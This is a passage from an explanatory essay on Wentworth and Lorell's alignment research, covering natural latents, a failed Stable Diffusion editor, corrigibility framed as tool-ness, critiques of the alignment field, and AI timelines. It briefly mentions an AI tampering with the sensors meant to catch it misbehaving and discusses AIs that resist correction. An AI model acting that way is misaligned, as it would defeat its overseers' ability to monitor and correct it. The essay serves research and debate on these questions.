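Here K(Λ′ | Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs all the data, and O( ) allows for a constant factor. When the customer's string and the bartender's each satisfy both conditions, a short program converts either into the other. If vodka is the only drink, the bartender can pour a new vodka by combining the shared string with new random details, and the customer will recognise it as vodka.

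When there are several kinds of drink, the inductors search for a way to divide the drinks into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information that would help to compress them. Eight drinks might be divided into 1, 2, 5 and 7, then 3 and 4, then 6 and 8. If an exact division exists, it is the only one, because two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information. Both inductors will therefore find it.

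This adds a second way to find categories. In the iris test the parts were measurements of one flower, while here they are whole drinks, so nobody has to choose features. That avoids the biggest gap in the teacup sketch, although Wentworth and Lorell don't present it as a fix. They leave unifying the two methods to future work. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth cites the bar version as the example of how natural latents can determine which clusters to use.

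The argument relies on strong assumptions. Both inductors see the same drinks, already separated into individual drinks, which the authors call their most egregious simplification. Beer and wine also have much in common, such as being liquids in glasses. The authors answer that both parties already know such things, so the comparison covers only what remains, and they guess that natural latents organise this background knowledge too. One reader thought that step needed more justification and wanted a rigorous example of a latent that meets the conditions. The same reader was still impressed that the theory also worked without probability, which suggested that it didn't depend on one formalism. Shortest programs also can't be computed in general, so no real mind could follow the method exactly.

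Another objection, made under the June post, was that inductors predict their own perceptions, and two of them in the same room perceive it from different angles. People may describe the world in third-person terms largely because they need to talk to one another, which inductors don't. Wentworth said he hadn't thought of this before. He answered that concepts which can be matched across minds are the ones to understand first, and that even inductors might not use many concepts that can't be matched.

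The program-length version looks relevant to the gap Wentworth had admitted in 2023, abstraction without uncertainty, as in pure mathematics, because program length is defined for a fixed string that nobody is uncertain about. But the July post doesn't mention the gap, and in the 2024 update Wentworth says only that he had wanted a Solomonoff version of the theory "for years". The new version would probably fill little of the gap. A very short program lists all the prime numbers, so what two long stretches of the list have in common is tiny by this measure, and the theorem's error terms could be much larger.

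Wentworth returned to shortest programs in *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* (2026). Lorell had no part in the post, though it grew out of their joint work. If one near-shortest program for some data first builds a string S₁, such as a library for simulating physics, and another first builds S₂, such as a library for modelling beliefs and preferences, then a third near-shortest program exists that builds both and produces the data from them. Wentworth calls the result "kind of toy", because programs for real data would probably begin by defining shared languages and libraries, and their parts wouldn't be self-contained.

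### Is this a theory of meaning?

The June post's title annoyed at least one reader, who thought it dismissed a huge and varied field and that the project was far narrower than "semantics". Wentworth replied that Lorell had suggested softening the title and the opening, but Wentworth had wanted to keep them to signal to people who had already given up on classical semantics. He expected most of the useful help to come from them, and he accepted that this would alienate linguists. He objects that the classical approach, which goes back to the logician Richard Montague, leaves out the real world. The computational approaches he had seen mostly extract meaning from text, so they relate words only to other words.

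The same reader thought the post conflated three sets of concepts, each much smaller than the one before: all the concepts people have, the ones they can communicate, and the ones with an established word. Wentworth answered the complaint about framing but not this one. Someone else replied that finding out which concepts people can communicate was the whole point of the post. That is fair, but the third set is still a problem for the argument from children, because how children learn words is evidence about which concepts get words, and The Plan may need concepts that nobody has named.

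A different commenter doubted that anyone can characterise human concepts except as whatever a human brain's learning algorithm produces. The commenter's examples included "contaminate", which implies someone with preferences, "salient", which implies someone with limited attention, and "butterfingers", which implies someone who can follow a colourful analogy. Wentworth called the list some of the most substantive pushback he had received in four years of work on natural abstraction. Visual words like "edge" and "dappled" didn't worry him, because researchers had found such features in image networks early on. He thought attention could be described without most of the human learning algorithm. He largely conceded the point about analogies and value-laden words, adding that an alien mind might form our value-laden concepts to model us, but would probably have to model much of our learning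 algorithm to do so. This is a serious concession, because The Plan needs value-laden concepts to state a good target.

The commenter also worried that working out how minds form such concepts is the hard part of building general AI, and that encouraging this work is therefore risky. Wentworth replied that recognising the right concepts doesn't give anyone an efficient way to learn them, and that he expected this work to be several large steps from being used to build general AI.

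A critic commenting on the 2025 update accused Wentworth and Lorell of jumping from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction, a mistake Francis Bacon had warned against. The critic also thought they blurred the distinction between particular objects and categories, which formal semantics covers in its first lessons. A second commenter agreed that they were working on extremely simple cases, and thought asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy.

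The complaint about lumping applies less to the teacup sketch, which has one latent for a particular cup's shape and another for the category. The critic had stopped following the research in detail in mid-2024. The complaint about examples is harder to answer, because the evidence on word meaning is one small dataset and two informal stories. The critic recommends studying particular words in detail and generalising slowly. In 2024 Wentworth had himself suggested that somebody else go through a very large number of natural-language examples and guess which meanings different minds would converge on.

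## Why did priorities change between the 2023 and 2024 updates?

At the end of 2023, Wentworth thought natural latents had basically solved the biggest problem with his mathematics of abstraction, its poor handling of approximation. That left the theory-practice gap, the work needed to turn a correct theory into something that works on real systems. He and Lorell planned to cross it by building a product, since users would show them where the theory failed. A year later, their first attempt at a product had failed, and Wentworth had largely stopped expecting the rest of the field to share the work.

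### The image editor

The product was an image editor built on Stable Diffusion, a widely used network that generates pictures. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to find natural latents inside the network and let the user change them. Other people had built similar tools, but the pair hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that editing would feel like directly changing things in the picture. For example, they wanted the user to be able to move a single person's head.

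Wentworth and Lorell tried to "speedrun" the gap between theory and practice by taking the easiest and hackiest option at every step. Even a basically correct theory usually needs many rounds of trial and new insight before it works in practice. They thought it probably wouldn't be that easy, but expected to learn something useful if it wasn't. When Wentworth published *The Plan − 2023 Version*, they had been working on the project for a couple of months, and he still hoped for a simple product and "proper market feedback". After three or four months, the editor didn't work very well and, more importantly to him, they had got little useful feedback. He reports that he and Lorell both now consider the project "a pretty major mistake".

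He doesn't explain why they learned so little from the failure, but the strategy itself is a likely cause. Because they took a shortcut at every step, a bad edit alone wouldn't show whether the theory was wrong, one of the shortcuts had spoiled the edit, or the network stored the concept in some other form.

Wentworth said he had about the same degree of success with the editor as in an experiment he reported in 2022, although the editor's result looks worse. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he wrote that he had calculated "local" natural abstractions in an image-generating network and that this "worked quite well". Asked about the difference, he explained that the earlier network was a small one for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and that in 2022 he had been satisfied if he could move anything in the picture in any natural way. So the editor isn't evidence that the theory got worse,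 and the same success on a much larger network may be an improvement. Still, the pair developed natural latents between the two experiments, and the new theory brought no obvious large improvement in what they could do with a real network.

The commenter who asked also recalled Wentworth's 2022 warning that theory was moving faster than he expected and practice slightly slower, which could be a sign of theory losing touch with reality. Wentworth replied that practice had since gone about as he expected. In 2021 he had privately estimated that the whole Plan would take eight years, three for the core concepts and five for the gap between theory and practice, so he had left room for a failed first attempt.

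### What else they tried in 2024

The pair then spent a few months on smaller, mostly theoretical projects. Besides the work on word meaning and Solomonoff inductors, they wrote up a toy coherence theorem. Coherence theorems show that an agent that avoids certain kinds of waste must act as if it were maximising expected utility, and Wentworth thinks theirs is currently the best illustration of how such theorems should work. They also built a model of an agent that resolved Wentworth's most pressing confusions about what kind of thing human values are. At the end of the year they still hadn't written up a version of the second law of thermodynamics for agents that are part of the world they observe, or further improvements to natural latents.

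They spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, which has yielded nothing notable so far. The work appealed to them because it might lead to another product. A fluid simulator can't track every small eddy, so engineers choose by hand which summary statistics to keep at each scale and write code for each level. A natural latent is supposed to be such a summary, so in the ideal case the theory would choose the statistics automatically and make today's simulators obsolete.

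*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes two gaps in the theory that a simulator would probably encounter. Natural latents may help identify which variables belong in a high-level law, but they reveal little about the law itself. They also don't provide a way to fill in realistic detail for a small region. This first requires a realistic sample of the region's boundary, which Wentworth says they don't know how to get.

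The corrigibility work produced a more definite result. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that people can oversee and correct without it working against them. Wentworth mostly ignored the idea before 2022 because the properties people wanted from it seemed to him a grab-bag of tricks. A conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, helped change his mind. He concluded that if people value corrigibility, anyone aiming an AI at human values must also express corrigibility mathematically. The 2023 post listed this as a problem to work on after the grand theorem, though Wentworth thought other people could start on part of it earlier.

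In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, published in June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell propose that a thing is corrigible exactly insofar as it is useful to think of it as a tool. They start from how people plan. Someone decides to decorate a flat with paintings and leaves for later how to attach them to the wall. Many plans have similar gaps, and a tool makes a cluster of them easy to fill. It has to do this without disturbing the rest of the plan, whatever that is. A screwdriver that sprays flames out of the back is a bad tool because people often need to turn screws in wooden buildings. Users also need to see what is happening and correct it, and a drill that gives no sign when the torque jumps will strip screws and crack wood.

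They checked the idea against a list of desirable properties by Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher. Some properties fit well, such as having no goals beyond the task. They rejected others, including a separate system that translates the AI's behaviour into human-level explanations, since a screwdriver is corrigible without one. Lorell leaned slightly towards the view that a corrigible system must be modular inside, with messages between the modules that people can interpret, while Wentworth leaned slightly against it.

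As a result, nobody can simply ask a corrigible AI to "solve alignment". A tool fills a gap in the user's plan, and a user who is confused about the problem can't say where the gaps are.

The proposal still lacks a way to measure anything. What counts as a side effect depends on how people divide plans into subproblems, and Wentworth and Lorell leave open which patterns in the world lead different people to make the same divisions. They also don't know what makes something visible or correctable. So the project led back to abstraction, as Wentworth's argument about bottlenecks predicts, though he and Lorell had framed the question in terms of abstraction from the start. A commenter objected that people might want a corrigible AI to do sweeping things with many side effects, and that some tool-like AIs might be hard to correct. If so, being a tool and being correctable are separate properties,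 even though screwdrivers have both.

### Why images before language?

At the end of 2024, Wentworth and Lorell were working on another project with an image generator. Most interpretability researchers were studying language models, which Wentworth called a mistake. At that stage he cared less about the insides of networks than about which patterns in the world a network learns. He wanted to start from data as close to the physical world as possible, whereas text already consists of high-level symbols people have produced.

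Several commenters disagreed. One asked why patterns of pixels should be any closer to reality than patterns of words. Wentworth replied that a researcher might find a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model, but would need a further and very complicated investigation to learn what it implies about actual humans and dogs. In an image generator trained on photographs, a relationship between the human parts and the dog parts of a picture shows fairly directly where humans and dogs tend to be relative to each other. To find this relationship, the researcher will also have had to work out many of the lower-level patterns that make up a human or a dog.

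The commenter answered that interpretability is nowhere near asking whether an AI will kill anyone. Researchers are still asking, for example, when networks become modular and how they correct errors in their own activations, and the answers should be much the same for any realistic training data. Wentworth thought the problem was that such questions are all about the inside of the network. He blamed the focus on language models for making the step to the outside world seem so distant.

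Another commenter pointed out that a picture is a messy grid of coloured dots seen from one angle, while text is clean and already maps onto concepts people understand. Wentworth replied that the processing that turns the mess into concepts is one of the main things researchers need to understand, and that text hides it. Another objection was that interpretability methods reportedly work better in practice on bigger and smarter models, though others in the thread doubted this. One suggested trying the pair's ideas on absurdly oversized image models.

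Wentworth has the better case if the aim is to match a network's concepts to physical things, but the commenters do if it is to find general laws of how networks learn. The 2026 findings about single neurons, for example, came from language models. His choice of images also has a drawback for The Plan, which needs value-laden concepts, because photographs contain much less information about fairness or promises than about dogs.

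Another reason he gave for not relying on language models was that findings about today's networks may not stay relevant, even without another breakthrough. If a future model in effect simulates a society of people talking to one another, the relationship between its words and their effects in the world will be very different from that in a simple text predictor.

### Giving up on the field

In 2021 Wentworth had put the chance of The Plan working before AI killed everyone at "better than 50/50", with a median estimate of 10–15 years until advanced AI arrived. He was counting on help, since he expected alignment to become a "paradigmatic" field within five years, meaning researchers would agree on the main questions and tools.

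A year later he thought this was happening. By early 2022 he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had converged on roughly the same problem of abstraction, and interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He put a 40% chance on the field converging within one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Many interpretability researchers hadn't yet accepted that they needed a mathematical account of the structures in the environment, but he expected their experiments to convince them fairly quickly.

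By the end of 2024 he had largely given up this hope, and put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". The forecast had been only 40%, so its failure was not very surprising. But much of his optimism had depended on the field coming together, and he no longer expected that to happen later either.

Wentworth gave his reasons in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post of 26 December 2024. He compares the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks most researchers work on easy problems, whether or not humanity must solve them to survive.

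Part of Wentworth's explanation is selection. One newcomer works for a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Another works on having AIs debate each other, gets some small results, and stays because he feels he is making progress. Funders keep paying him, and nobody can easily measure whether his work helps humanity survive. Wentworth thinks something similar happens at AI companies, where a chief executive who wants to race ahead will adopt the ideas of whichever safety thinker seems to permit it.

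He also thinks researchers flinch away from hard problems. For example, a researcher notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors meant to catch it misbehaving, spends a few seconds wondering how to do without trustworthy sensors, doesn't see where to start, and goes back to something easier. The researcher justifies this afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier problem will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the hard one.

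Wentworth puts most of the blame on recruitment through student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He thinks the core problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree. He would recruit physicists and let them form a mostly separate community. In 2022 he had thought that his version of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, saved participants at least three years, and that the field now had a training programme that could grow. But by 2024 he had concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

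In the post, Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working under the streetlight and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. A later reviewer wrote that he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. The reviewer also repeated another researcher's point that most work in many fields is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the problem.

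The selection story is plausible, but as Wentworth admits, the same pattern would appear if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The story still explains his change of plan, because waiting for the field made little sense if he was right about it.

### How much more could two people do?

Wentworth and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves, with any outside help coming from fewer people on narrower projects. Earlier in 2024 they had estimated they would need to become about three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because he estimated that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. The further gain would make him about nine to twelve times as productive as he was alone.

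He doesn't say how he arrived at these impressions. He expected much of the second increase to come from an empirical feedback loop, in which the pair would quickly learn from tests on real systems what to fix. The image editor was meant to start that loop, but at the end of 2024 they still didn't have it running. He took some comfort that two people had already got well beyond where he would have expected in 2020.

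### Ten years or three

Wentworth thought that how much time he and Lorell had depended on whether models like OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, would reach "criticality", perhaps with a better base model underneath. Criticality is the point at which an AI can improve itself autonomously and in more than narrow ways. His median guess was that these models wouldn't reach it and that the excitement was very overblown, though he wasn't very confident.

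If he was right, the field was still about one breakthrough on the scale of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) away from AI capable of criticality. That would take around ten years, and he thought another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, was likely within a year or so. If he was wrong, criticality was two to three years away. Any good outcome would then probably require handing much of alignment research to AI, and the main limit would be how well humans understood the problem.

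Wentworth's two timelines led to much the same work. In 2023 he said he would change strategy only if the time left fell to about 18–24 months, which he thought was enough, with a safety margin, to put something together from the best available understanding. Even his short timeline was slightly longer than that.

At first the reasoning models showed some of the limits he expected. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, they became much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. That led a senior employee at one AI company to expect general AI later than before. By early 2026 many people thought this was changing, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still treats the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting.

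The AI winter didn't come, though 80,000 Hours reports that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks. The best attempts to measure the problem are odd experiments, such as a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

These experiments don't show how close AI is to criticality in Wentworth's sense, because running a shop is a different task from improving an AI. But he had thought an AI winter likely if the excitement was overblown, and none has come, which counts against his longer timeline. His shorter timeline runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027. If it is roughly right, there is already less time left than the threshold he gave for changing strategy.

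### The next foothold

The 2025 update gives no new odds or dates. A commenter asked how Wentworth's timelines had changed, and suggested a middle case in which progress continues but criticality is still about five years away. Wentworth repeats that if timelines are short, he and Lorell mostly plan to keep working on foundational questions until very late.

Their focus within those questions did change. Wentworth and Lorell still published on natural latents in 2025, but their main aim was now to find "the next foothold", another piece of theory as useful as natural latents had been. Wentworth describes the search as wide open. Besides the missing laws and the problem of realistic detail, his questions about the physical world include which ways of representing information are natural, and why technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency charts, nearly always consist of boxes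 joined by lines.

A commenter suggested that this may reflect people more than the world. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows and no one could follow it. Someone else thought it might be possible to explain, more roughly, why it is −98°C rather than −108°C. If the first commenter is right, the diagrams show which parts of the world human minds can handle, and an AI could use very different diagrams.

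In studying minds, the pair want to learn how a network represents its environment without first knowing what the environment contains. They could then examine trained networks to see which abstractions are natural. Wentworth cites a rough piece, *Toward Statistical Mechanics of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure*, as an example of the kind of result they want, though he says it is probably not the right approach.

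The critic who thought the pair had generalised from too few examples also couldn't see progress on anything like the estimated scale of three to four times. They asked for concrete plans or evidence that the theory would help to point an AI at a goal. Another commenter called the approach incomplete because it covers theory but not engineering, though they thought Wentworth already allowed for that. The update contains little evidence that would answer the critic. It doesn't mention a product or whether the pair had become more productive, and the feedback it describes comes from checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. A search for new foundations can go a long time without visible results, whether it is going well or badly.

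The pair's 2026 proof about noisy and strict natural latents tidies up the foothold they already had.
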